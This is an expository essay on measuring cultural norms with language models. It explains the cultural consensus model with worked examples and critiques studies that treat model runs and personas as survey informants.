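| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models appear to do at least as well as people, but their scores improved much less when the task changed from picking to coordinating. People's choices were close to random when they simply picked, and their scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they had to match someone. The models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of their agreement was already present when they had no reason to consider a partner. When Aharon and colleagues mixed models from three families, people in Nottingham did clearly better than the mixed group at both guessing and coordinating.

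Two groups can also get nearly the same score while agreeing on different answers. People in Nottingham who were asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario coordinated on Florida and scored 2.88. The models scored 2.86 by choosing Ontario, the only option in Canada, when their prompt recommended the option most unlike the others. A Nottingham player paired with one of these models would usually have won nothing.

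The models did much better on the days of the week when the prompt placed them in Nottingham and paired them with someone from there. They chose Saturday night nearly every time, as people had, and scored 4.74. The same prompt did not help with Florida. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. On a question with five years to choose from, people mostly guessed 2000, while GPT-oss-120B, reasoning at length with the Nottingham prompt, often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, a fact few residents would expect a stranger to use.

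Aharon and colleagues report that this cultural prompt brought the models' coordination with one another up to or above the human level. When they pooled answers from people and GPT-oss-120B, the coordination score in Nottingham was 0.87 lower than for people alone. The cultural prompt reduced that gap to 0.49, and in Amsterdam it reduced the gap from 0.54 to 0.09. Some of the improvement may have come from telling the models that their partner was a person, since the basic prompts said it was another language model.

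These games test which answers stand out, and nobody in Nottingham would disapprove of a player who chose Wednesday evening, but their design would still suit the duty matrix. A researcher could ask a model whether a young woman should stand for her teacher and then, in fresh runs, ask it to match the answer most people in her town would give. If the two sets of answers were the same, the model's own judgement might happen to fit the town's, or the model might have ignored the second instruction. The researcher could separate these explanations by choosing duties on which the town's residents say their private opinion differs from the general one. Testing whether the model would act on the expectations it predicted would need a different experiment.

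## The cultural consensus model

When Galarnyk and colleagues scored language models against people, they treated the most common human answer as the right one. This gives every participant an equal vote, including those who are guessing, and it produces an answer even when the group has no shared view. The cultural consensus model addresses both problems. Researchers use informants' answers alone to estimate how much each informant knows and to infer the answer key, which is the list of answers that are correct by the standards of the culture.

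Bernard's *Cultural consensus analysis* compares the method to recovering a lost test key from the answers of the people who took the test. This can work because people who know a subject tend to give the same answers, while people who don't know it make different mistakes. Boster had noticed this pattern when he walked Aguaruna informants through their gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with other people were also the most consistent when he asked again, which suggests that they knew the plants. In 1986, Romney, Weller and Batchelder's *Culture as Consensus* turned this observation into a formal model.

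### Three assumptions

In the consensus model, an informant's competence, *D*, is the probability that the informant knows the correct answer to a question and doesn't have to guess. It runs from 0 to 1. The model rests on three assumptions:

1. Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for all informants.
2. Informants' answers are related only through the answer key (conditional independence).
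3. Each informant has the same competence on every question, so all the questions are equally difficult.

Two Indonesian hosts who both learned the custom may agree that a wrapped present should be opened later. Their agreement is compatible with conditional independence. But if one host copied the other, or both picked up the same mistake from a guidebook, their answers would match for a reason unrelated to the answer key, and a researcher would mistake the match for cultural knowledge. Runs of a single language model are likely to share mistakes in this way.

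The basic version also assumes that informants who don't know an answer are equally likely to choose any option, but many people lean towards "yes" when they are unsure.

### From matches to competence

Suppose each question has *L* options. An informant who doesn't know the answer guesses correctly 1/*L* of the time, so an informant with competence *D* answers correctly with probability *D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*. With five options and a competence of 0.7, that probability is 0.76.

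Informants *i* and *j* both know the answer with probability *D<sub>i</sub>D<sub>j</sub>*, and then they match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and an even guess matches the other person's answer 1/*L* of the time. The probability of a match is therefore

$$M_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}$$

Rearranging this gives

$$\frac{L\,M_{ij} - 1}{L - 1} = D_iD_j$$

The researcher can calculate the left side, called corrected agreement, by counting how often two people gave the same answer. The right side contains only their competences, so the answer key does not appear in the equation.

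For example, imagine that three Indonesians, Putri, Eko and Sari, answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about manners.

| Pair | Proportion of matches | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Putri and Eko | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Putri and Sari | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Eko and Sari | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Each corrected agreement is the product of two unknown competences. Multiplying the two that involve Putri and dividing by the third cancels out Eko and Sari:

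$$D_{\text{Putri}}^2 = \frac{0.72 \times 0.45}{0.40} = 0.81$$

Putri's competence is therefore 0.9. Dividing 0.72 by 0.9 gives 0.8 for Eko, and dividing 0.45 by 0.9 gives 0.5 for Sari.

In real data from 40 questions, chance would typically move a corrected agreement of 0.40 up or down by about 0.15, which would noticeably change all three competence estimates.

### From competence to answers

Suppose Putri and Eko say that a host should put a wrapped present aside, and Sari says no. With two options, their chances of answering a question correctly are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.75. If "yes" is correct, the probability of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.25, or about 0.214. If "no" is correct, it is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.75, or about 0.004. A researcher who started with no preference between the two can combine these numbers using Bayes' theorem:

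$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{0.214}{0.214 + 0.004} \approx 0.98$$

For yes-or-no questions, this amounts to a weighted vote in which each informant's vote counts for

$$\ln\frac{1 + D}{1 - D}$$

Putri's vote is worth 2.94, Eko's 2.20 and Sari's 1.10. If Putri alone said yes, the other two would narrowly outvote her, and the probability of "no" would be about 0.59. If Sari's competence were only 0.3, her vote would be worth 0.62 and Putri would outvote the other two.

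### One factor or several

Three informants provide three equations for three unknown competences, which leaves no extra equations to test the assumptions. With 41 informants, there are 820 pairs, and therefore 820 equations, for only 41 unknowns. Sampling error alone will prevent any set of competences from fitting all 820 equations exactly, but the researcher can check how closely the best set fits.

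To do this, the researcher puts the corrected agreements into an agreement matrix, a table with a row and a column for each informant. Factor analysis then finds the competences whose products come closest to the numbers in the table. A second factor fits what those products leave unexplained, a third fits what remains after that, and so on. The eigenvalue of each factor measures how much of the table it accounts for. With perfect data from Putri, Eko and Sari, the first eigenvalue would be the sum of their squared competences, 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.25 = 1.70, and the others would be zero.

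If everyone is answering from the same key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, and the rest should be small. All the competences should also be positive, because a negative one means someone systematically disagrees with the group. Romney and colleagues said only that the first factor should be "several times" as large as the second. Researchers later settled on a ratio of at least three. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger 1999) lists this rule along with a reasonably high average competence and no negative values.

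The threshold of three is a convention and does not follow from the mathematics. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an alternative from a family of measures that compare a model's errors with those of a simpler prediction.

### Tests with known answers

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students in a university student union 40 true-or-false statements, such as "Albany is the capital of New York". They then estimated each student's competence twice, once from the matches between students' answers and once from the student's actual score, corrected for guessing.

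The two estimates had a correlation of 0.93 and averaged 0.54 and 0.49. The first eigenvalue was 13.95 and the second 2.71, a ratio of about 5. The inferred answer key was right for 39 of the 40 statements. The exception was the statement that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus, which most of the students believed. Kirk Douglas played the role.

The correlation shows that matches can stand in for a test score, but it is weaker evidence that they measure knowledge. Both estimates come from the same answers, so a student who makes lucky guesses gets a higher score and also matches the better students more often. If all 41 students had known the same amount, luck alone would have given their corrected scores a standard deviation of about 0.14. The actual figure was 0.19, so roughly half of the variance could have come from luck. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* addresses this problem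 by testing whether some people really agree with the cultural answers more than others.

Two class examinations gave similar results. The estimates had a correlation of 0.98 for 60 students taking a test with five options per question, and 0.89 for 35 students taking one with four.

Romney and colleagues also tried the method on four of the original students, two with high competence and two with low. It gave the right answer to 37 of the 40 questions. On 30 of these questions at least three students agreed, and the majority answer was always right. On the other ten the students split two against two. The weighted vote got seven of these right, compared with an average of five for tossing a coin, so the weights helped only slightly. With all 41 students, a simple majority vote would probably have produced nearly the same answer key. In large groups, the consensus model is useful mainly for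 checking whether a single answer key exists.

### Contagious diseases and hot remedies

The clearest example of that check comes from Weller's fieldwork in a Guatemalan town. She asked people to divide 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, and then into those needing hot or cold medicine. Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America share beliefs about hot and cold much as they share beliefs about contagion.

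For contagion, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%. The 24 informants had an average competence of 0.82. All of them said that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were contagious and that arthritis, diabetes and four other conditions were not.

For hot and cold medicine, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first. This could mean there were two groups with opposite beliefs, so Romney and colleagues analysed the 12 with positive values separately. They found no dominant factor in this group either, and concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases needed hot or cold medicine. A majority vote would still have produced a hot or cold label for nearly every disease.

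The contagion data fit the consensus model well overall, but not for every disease. With an average competence of 0.82, about two of the 24 informants should answer incorrectly for any given disease. For amoebas, malaria and polio, seven or eight informants disagreed with the majority. If the model's assumptions held, only about one disease in 240 would have that many dissenters. These three diseases were probably harder to answer for than the rest, which would violate the assumption that all questions are equally difficult.

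Romney and colleagues nevertheless reported confidence above 99.99% for all 27 diseases. In simulations, they found that the method as a whole withstood fairly large differences in how difficult the questions were, but they warned against relying much on the answer to any single question. This warning matters for mapping norms because the most interesting result may well be a single surprising norm.

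### How many informants are enough

The paper includes a table of how many informants a researcher needs for true-or-false questions, assuming the informants are about equally competent. The figures below are the numbers needed to classify 95% of the questions with at least 99% confidence.

| Average competence | Informants needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 4 |

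To classify 99% of the questions with 99.9% confidence, a researcher needs 16 informants with an average competence of 0.7, or 12 with an average of 0.8.

These samples are tiny compared with the 300 to 1,000 people that textbooks on psychological testing recommended. Romney and colleagues defend them by arguing that their assumptions are strict, that people agree strongly about the domains studied, and that the researcher wants only one correct answer per question. These sample sizes are therefore valid only if the assumptions hold. If six of nine informants had copied their answers from the other three, the researcher would effectively have only three informants, even if the calculated confidence was high.

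### Ratings and the informal version

Many questions about norms use a scale, for example from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate". The formal model doesn't cover these, because it requires separate options such as true and false. *Cultural consensus theory* (2007) describes an informal version that gives similar information with fewer assumptions. The researcher correlates each pair of informants' ratings across all the questions, without correcting for guessing, and factors the table of correlations. An informant's loading on the first factor, which measures how closely that person follows the group's pattern, replaces competence. The answer to each question is the average rating, weighted toward informants with higher loadings.

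The informal and formal versions can give opposite results from the same answers. *Developing, validating, and delivering a cultural model of credit unions* (Gatewood and Lowe, 2016) describes a pilot study in which 30 employees at two credit unions (financial cooperatives owned by their members) rated 14 statements about credit unions from 1 to 6. The informal version gave an eigenvalue ratio of 1.3, which indicates no consensus. When Gatewood and Lowe reduced the same ratings to "agree" or "disagree" and used the formal version, the ratio was 10.

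The difference is probably because the statements were all worded positively. Suppose one employee rates four statements 5, 6, 5, 6 and another rates them 6, 5, 6, 5. Both agree with every statement, so they match perfectly on the agree-or-disagree version. But a correlation depends only on how each person's ratings vary around their own average. Here the two sets of ratings vary in opposite directions, so the correlation is −1.

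The higher ratio is not reliable on its own, because a habit of answering "agree" can look just like shared knowledge. Two people who know nothing but say "agree" 80% of the time will match on 68% of questions. Their corrected agreement is 0.36, which makes each appear to have a competence of 0.6.

Gatewood and Lowe solved this in a larger study by pairing statements with their opposites, so that an employee who agreed with everything would contradict themselves. With 50 such statements and 343 employees, the ratio was 15 for the ratings and 17 for the agree-or-disagree version. A researcher asking a language model about manners should likewise balance the questions so that "yes" is the expected answer to about half.

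### An answer key is not a schema

The credit union employees agreed strongly with one another once they had statements to judge. But in the earlier pilot interviews, none of them could coherently explain what a credit union was or how it differed from a bank. Gatewood and Lowe had to assemble an explanation from more than 1,000 separate remarks. They concluded that most employees could pass a multiple-choice test on credit unions but would fail an essay test.

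An answer key lists the answers to a set of questions but not the schema that connects them. Someone who has learned a schema for gifts can work out what to do with a half-open gift bag, even if none of the key's 40 questions about gifts covered it. Different schemas can also lead to the same key. Chinese and Malaysian hosts may both answer that a wrapped present should not be opened right away, the Chinese host out of humility and the Malaysian host to avoid embarrassment if the present disappoints. If all the questions were about when to open presents, the hosts could easily appear to share one culture. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to ask about their reasons, or about cases where the two reasons lead to different conduct, such as when the host already knows that the present is good.

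*Remembering What One Knows and the Construction of the Past* (Garro, 2000) compared consensus theory with schema theory using accounts of diabetes among the Anishinaabe, an Indigenous people in Canada. Interviews in three Anishinaabe communities had combined open questions about the illness with true-or-false statements. Both methods pointed to the same set of explanations, but people framed and emphasised them differently. Garro concluded that schema theory described people's knowledge better, although consensus analysis had been critical to reaching that conclusion.

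This is a good reason to use both methods. Gatewood describes their strengths and weaknesses as almost opposite. Consensus analysis measures how widely knowledge is shared, which studies of cultural models usually don't do, but it breaks that knowledge into pieces. *Validating Cultural Models With Cultural Consensus Theory* (2023) recommends several ways to combine them. Researchers can compare the themes from open interviews with the answers that people agree on. They can also turn a proposed schema into explicit statements and ask people about them, as Gatewood and Lowe did. With a language model, this again requires fresh runs. The most demanding option is to use the shared answers to predict something else about daily life. In an early example, Weller, Romney and Orr measured how closely people's views on disciplining children matched the group's, and used this to predict whether their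 families used corporal punishment.

### Agreement, truth and approval

In the consensus model, "correct" means only what members of a culture would accept as the answer. Seventeen of the 24 Guatemalan informants classified polio as not contagious. The method therefore almost certainly recorded "not contagious" as the correct answer, with very high confidence, although polio spreads easily from person to person. The result is useful for studying what people in the town believe, but it would be a poor basis for medical advice.

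Agreement doesn't always indicate a distinct cultural belief system either. The student quiz easily passed the eigenvalue test, but Romney and colleagues say that its mix of capitals, actors and inventors was only an illustration and did not represent a pattern of culture. Aunger points to Americans who had no traditional system for classifying foods as "hot" or "cold" but still agreed on which were which, perhaps because they were thinking of spiciness and serving temperature.

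Romney and colleagues also say that the model is for domains where people agree strongly, and that its assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between informants is much below 0.3. The average correlation was 0.69 for the contagion answers and 0.13 for the hot-cold answers. When data fail the test, the informants may have no common knowledge of the domain, the questions may not belong to a single domain, or something else may have gone wrong. When data pass, Romney and colleagues say that the dominant, all-positive first factor ensures that the informants share one culture. Later researchers have questioned this and developed models with more than one answer key.

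They also exclude personal preferences, which they say need a different kind of model. This exclusion is easy to overlook when the questions are about norms. Two hosts could both know exactly what their town expects, and so have a competence of 1, yet disagree when asked what a host should do.

The competence scores in the credit union study may reflect approval as well as knowledge. Employees with higher competence also tended to be more committed to credit unions, with a correlation of 0.57. Gatewood and Lowe suggest that understanding what a credit union is makes employees more committed to credit unions. But the questionnaire asked whether they agreed with statements about the kind of business they worked for. Loyal employees may have agreed with the flattering statements because they approved of credit unions, whether or not they understood them better than their colleagues did.

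## Language models as survey respondents

A consensus analysis needs several informants, and a researcher can have language models complete thousands of questionnaires in an afternoon. Domanski and colleagues (2024) applied the consensus framework to models in *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus*. They found that GPT-4 was more accurate than people at judging which speakers' transcribed words were most alike. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) analysed models' answers to a values survey alongside those of human respondents.

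### Sixty answer sheets for each country

Pothugunta and Lalor used the World Values Survey, which asks national samples around the world about their beliefs. They chose ten countries and 146 questions in 12 domains. They treated Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands as "single-culture" countries because most residents belong to the same ethnic group, although ethnicity is only a rough stand-in for culture. They treated Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States as "multi-culture" countries. The chance that two randomly chosen residents differ in ethnicity is about 1% in Japan and 66% in Peru, according to figures from around 2000.

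Ten models answered every question under six prompts, which produced 60 rows of answers per country. The temperature was 0, so each model gave its most probable answer. Most prompts asked how someone from the country would answer, with small changes in the instructions, and one told the model that it was a citizen taking a survey. None of the models is recent, and five are versions of Qwen, so half of the rows come from one model family.

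Pothugunta and Lalor first added these rows to the human data and calculated a competence score for every person and model. They then ran separate consensus analyses for people and models and compared the results with two measures. Consensus consistency is the proportion of questions on which the two answer keys match after rounding. The difference in variance is

$$\Delta_{VE} = VE_{\text{models}} - VE_{\text{people}}$$

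where *VE* is the share of variance that the first factor explains. A positive value means that the models agreed with one another more than people did. The table gives the averages for seven of the domains.

| Domain | Keys match, multi-culture | Keys match, single-culture | Δ, multi-culture | Δ, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.000 | 0.800 | +0.167 | +0.176 |
| Corruption | 0.800 | 0.880 | +0.228 | +0.121 |
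| Science and technology | 0.360 | 0.480 | +0.202 | +0.150 |
| Economic values | 0.280 | 0.320 | +0.139 | +0.082 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.440 | 0.360 | −0.031 | −0.305 |
| Ethical values and norms | 0.337 | 0.495 | −0.101 | −0.216 |
| Social values, norms and stereotypes | 0.608 | 0.630 | +0.042 | +0.065 |

Pothugunta and Lalor describe three patterns. On religion and corruption, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but agreed on them too strongly (consensus inflation). On science and economics, the models agreed with one another on answers that usually differed from people's (a heterogeneity gap). On happiness in the single-culture countries, the models matched few of people's answers and agreed with one another much less than people did (a consensus gap).

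The ethical questions matter most for mapping norms, and the models did badly on them. Their answer key matched the human key on about a third of these questions in the multi-culture countries and half in the single-culture ones. Ethics and happiness were the only domains where the models agreed with each other less than people did in both groups of countries. The mixture of models probably explains some of this. The largest Qwen model had high competence on ethics, while Llama3:70B had low competence. When Pothugunta and Lalor analysed each model separately, the smallest ones often showed the weakest agreement across prompts, particularly on ethics. Using only the stronger models might produce a firmer consensus, though not necessarily one closer to the human answers.

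### What the scores measure

The five questions in the happiness domain ask how often in the past year the family went without food, medicine, cash or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. None asks whether people are happy. The consensus model assumes that each question has one culturally correct answer, but a Dutch family that went hungry does not know less about Dutch culture than its neighbours do. In Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, most people can presumably answer "never" to nearly all five questions, so they agree because their circumstances are similar. The gap of −0.305, the largest in the study, is therefore weak evidence about shared knowledge. The two groups of countries also differ by only two answers, since their match rates of 0.440 and 0.360 correspond to 11 and 9 answers out of 25.

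Rounding makes the match rates hard to compare across domains. If the human average is 3.4 and the models' average is 3.6, the keys round to 3 and 4, so the question counts as a miss. Averages of 2.6 and 3.4 are further apart but count as a match. The corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten, so errors of a similar size relative to the scale will cause more misses on science. The survey also uses ten-point scales to ask how justifiable things like abortion are, which may have lowered the score for ethics. The average distance between the two keys, as a fraction of each question's scale, would be easier to interpret.

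In several domains, some models had higher competence than the average person. Pothugunta and Lalor rightly warn that this means only that the models' answers were close to the majority's. Someone who always gave the most common answer would outscore nearly everyone in the country, because most people disagree with the majority on some questions.

Their formula also hides disagreement. They take each informant's loading on the first factor, remove any minus sign, and divide by the 99th percentile of these values. Suppose four people rate four statements 1, 2, 4, 3 and a fifth rates them 4, 3, 1, 2. The fifth person's answers correlate at −1 with everyone else's, so the loadings are 0.447 for the four and −0.447 for the fifth. Without the minus sign, all five receive a competence of 1. The fifth person's answers then count fully towards the answer key, which changes from 1, 2, 4, 3 to 2, 2,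 3, 3. A model that reads a scale backwards could have this effect.

The direction of a factor is arbitrary, so software may return negative loadings for a group that agrees perfectly. Removing the signs fixes this, but reversing them all together would also fix it and still distinguish the dissenter from the rest of the group. Dividing by the 99th percentile creates another problem, because somebody always scores about 1, even in a group that answers at random.

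The share of variance needs care when there are few questions. Correlations ignore each informant's average and spread, so with *M* questions there are only *M* − 1 independent ways for the remaining patterns to differ. All the variance must fit into that many factors, and the largest factor cannot be smaller than the average one:

$$VE \geq \frac{1}{M-1}$$

With five questions, the first factor explains at least 25% of the variance even if nobody shares any knowledge. Chance pushes this share higher, especially in small groups. I roughly estimate that random answers would give about 32% for 60 informants and 26% for 1,460, which is about the survey's average sample per country. Subtracting the human share from the models' share removes the common minimum but not the extra share that chance gives the smaller group. The differences for religion and corruption are considerably larger than this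 six-point difference, so group size alone is unlikely to explain them. Shuffling each informant's answers among the questions many times and repeating the analysis would give a better baseline.

### Many copies of one informant

Two runs of the same model share its weights and therefore its mistakes, which violates the assumption of conditional independence. If the runs match on 95% of yes-or-no questions, their corrected agreement is 2 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. If they are also assumed to be equally competent, each has an estimated competence of √0.90, or about 0.95. The estimate would be the same if the model were wrong about nearly every custom, because the formula uses only how often the runs match. When both runs answer that an Indonesian host should open a present at once, the method gives that answer a probability of over 99.9%.

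Extra runs do little to help. If the errors of *n* informants all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, averaging their answers is worth about as much as averaging this many independent informants:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 60 rows and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the effective number of independent rows is about 2, and it would still be about 2 with 6,000 rows. The true correlation between the rows in Pothugunta and Lalor's study is unknown. It is presumably higher between rows from six prompts to one model than between rows from different companies' models, though those companies also train on much of the same public text.

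*A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026) had five models label lyrics for themes such as self-esteem, and found that the models consistently agreed with each other less than each model agreed with itself across rounds. A researcher who had repeated the labeling with only one model would have been too confident in the results.

Researchers can use persona prompts to give each run a different background, but this may not solve the problem. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that researchers should evaluate a model as a diverse population because it was trained on so many people's writing, but it is difficult to get the model to reproduce that diversity. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. They had Gemini 2.5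 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona, then compared the answers with those of the matching participant.

The models' answers correlated with the matching person's at 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini). They correlated with the estimated average answer for people with the same attributes at 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. The models therefore gave more typical answers than people did, which may explain how some models outscored people on competence. A real person's attributes accounted for 19% of the variance in human answers. On the same scale, the persona accounted for 62% with Gemini and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Rerunning the same persona added only 12% as much variation as remained among people after accounting for their attributes.

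The human answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions, and the models' answers along about five. Data with fewer dimensions tend to have a larger first factor, so personas can pass the eigenvalue test more easily than the people they imitate.

### Panels of four personas

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) applied the consensus test to panels made entirely of personas in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*. They wanted to adjust a model's moral choices to different countries without retraining it. For each of 20 countries, they used averages from the World Values Survey to write prompts for a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one for the country as a whole. Each persona judged 310 dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash.

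Dao-Sy and colleagues analysed two models, and every panel passed the test with both. The median ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second was 23.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 22.2 for Qwen2.5-14B, far above the usual threshold of 3. Pairs of personas agreed on 95.2% of the dilemmas with the 7B model and 94.0% with the 14B model. Dao-Sy and colleagues conclude that the four personas share "one coherent consensus rather than four unrelated views". They add that the personas did not all give identical answers, since they split on about one dilemma in ten.

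The same figures would result if the model had its own view of car crashes and the personas only occasionally changed it. If every pair in a panel has the same corrected agreement *c*, and the matrix has ones on its diagonal, the eigenvalue ratio for four informants is

$$\frac{1 + 3c}{1 - c}$$

This exceeds 3 whenever *c* is above one third. With two options, that means pairs match more than two thirds of the time. Four prompts to one model will easily pass this threshold unless the prompts change its answers a lot.

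Other results in the paper suggest that the personas are less specific to their countries. Dao-Sy and colleagues gave their system the profile of a different, randomly chosen country and measured how far its choices were from the target country's human preferences. For the smaller model, the average error rose only from 0.3561 to 0.3571, and the correct profile did better in just 11 of the 20 countries. For the larger model, it rose from 0.3949 to 0.4124, and the correct profile did better in 12. They also compared each country's output with the human preferences of a randomly assigned country, and the errors were no worse than with the right country. They accept that the profiles may not be accurate portrayals, and say that the evidence supports only the relevance of the profiles' content.

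Running the same test on a mixed panel, with one persona each from Vietnam, Germany, Iran and the United States, would help to decide between the two readings. If the ratio stayed above 20, the consensus would come mainly from the model. The researcher could also reword one persona four ways, since the wording alone might account for some of the split decisions.

### Shared seeds and favourite letters

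Dependence can also come from the software that runs the questionnaire. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied whether questions that models get right or wrong together depend on the same missing knowledge. Ali used the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix, as consensus analysis does, but correlated questions rather than informants. An eigenvalue larger than expected by chance means that models tend to get some group of questions right or wrong together.

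A model's knowledge does not change between runs, so if it answers a group of questions correctly in one run and incorrectly in another, the cause must be something those questions share within the run. Ali found no such groups in twelve tests where every answer had its own random seed, which determines the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens. Groups did appear when all the questions in a run shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. With a shared seed, a random number that happens to favour "B" on one question will favour it on others too.

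Ali then compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. Llama-3.2-1B chose "A" in 81% of its replies, so it seemed to know the questions whose correct answer was "A". When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. Removing this one small model cut the second eigenvalue, which measures the size of the pattern, from 49.9 to 35.0. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements of the options. A slight excess remained, which seemed to come mainly from two pairs of near-duplicate models, successive releases of Phi-3 and Llama-3. Llama-3.2-1B may also have contributed.

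These were small models, and larger ones may have weaker letter preferences. But Ali could detect the problem partly because the questions had known answers. On a values survey, a preference for "A" or "1" looks like an opinion, or like a shared culture if several models have it. Ali recommends giving every answer its own seed, rotating the options, and checking for near-duplicate models. Rotating a rating scale would make it confusing, but a researcher can reverse it and check whether the model's apparent opinion reverses too.

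### Informants who have read the results

The current wave of the World Values Survey has answers from 93,728 people in 64 countries, collected between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers have published the results and often use them to test language models, so a model's training data may describe the answers it is supposed to predict. The model would then resemble an informant who has studied the anthropologist's book. Two models trained on the same published results would also agree because of that shared source, which violates conditional independence even if the results are accurate.

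Doudkin (2026) shows in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* that a match with published totals proves little. Doudkin, who works at the company Minds AI Labs, had panels of up to 500 personas answer questions that allowed several choices, such as which events they had experienced in the past year. He also asked the same models directly, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The direct question was more accurate in all nine comparisons, with an average error of 6.27 percentage points, compared with 12.39 for the panels. The panels also left out common experiences. With two of five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of the real respondents had.

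A model could answer the direct question by recalling a published figure or by making a good estimate. To reduce the role of recall, Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups. Neither the panels nor the direct questions predicted these results better than the national figures did. This would fit with the models relying heavily on published totals, but three groups are too few to establish that they do.

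Asking a model to recite the table is a weak test of whether the table was in its training data. Doudkin's models declined to recite it, but he points out that they could still have remembered rough figures and adjusted them. The same objection applies to *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), which argues that a model that had memorised the survey would predict each country's figure almost exactly. A model could have been trained on the survey and still remember its figures only roughly.

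Data released after a model's training cutoff make a safer test, because the model can't have memorised them. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) used a survey wave released in October 2024 to test a model whose training data ended in April 2023. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) added the 2025 German election for the same reason. However, customs change more slowly than votes, and a model may have trained on older surveys with similar questions, so researchers studying norms should also write new questions. A model that has only memorised how many Indonesians value politeness will get little help from that figure when asked what to do with a half-open gift bag.

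### When the answers change with the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models: that a model's cultural leanings stay the same when the survey's format changes, that its leanings on a few issues predict the rest, and that a prompt can make it take a particular country's view. The study used five models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

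To test whether models' answers were stable, researchers asked them 180 opinion questions, listing the options in ascending or descending order and having the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of the differences between countries in the human data. Reversing the order of the options could therefore move a model's apparent position by more than a typical difference between countries.

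When models were asked to answer as people from a particular country, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. Using software to optimise the prompts with human answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a country's views than a model is. The comparison is probably too harsh on the models, because the human figures appear to be national averages, which lie close together. A resident who had to choose one point on a four-point scale would often be further from the national average than a neighbouring country's average is, so individual residents would be a fairer standard.

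An experiment by Khan and colleagues shows that the answer options can lead a model to express a preference it would not otherwise express. Earlier research had forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that the model valued some nationalities above others. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

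Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found similar instability in twelve models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked ten questions about values in 30 wordings and divided the variation within each model by the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, but it becomes large whenever the models agree with one another, even on the right answer. Their results on tone are easier to interpret. Making the prompt friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of national values, about the distance between some countries. Some models also refused to answer. Llama3.1-8B refused every wording of the questions about how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are, so its missing answers were on the kind of question that distinguishes cultures.

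*Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that a culturally competent respondent should show some of this instability. Many sociologists now think of culture as a repertoire of ways to act that people draw on as the situation requires, rather than as a fixed set of values. A person who opens a friend's present at once but sets the boss's aside is not being inconsistent. A survey that averages over the two situations would miss that the person knows how to act in each.

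The paper proposes a measure called persistence to separate skilled adaptation from random sensitivity to prompts:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{\text{shift in preference across substantive contexts}}{\text{shift in preference across incidental changes}}$$

Suppose a model's probability of advising a host to wait changes by an average of 0.40 when the giver changes from friend to boss, and by 0.10 when the researcher reverses the order of the options. The model's persistence is 0.40 divided by 0.10, or 4. If reversing the options also changed the probability by 0.40, persistence would be 1, and the difference between friend and boss would be hard to tell from noise.

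A model could have high persistence and still be wrong, for example by advising the host to tear open the boss's present and set the friend's aside. The paper therefore adds a second measure, repertoire alignment, which compares the model's answers with people's in each combination of question and context. The comparison requires human data for every combination, which the usual national averages don't provide.

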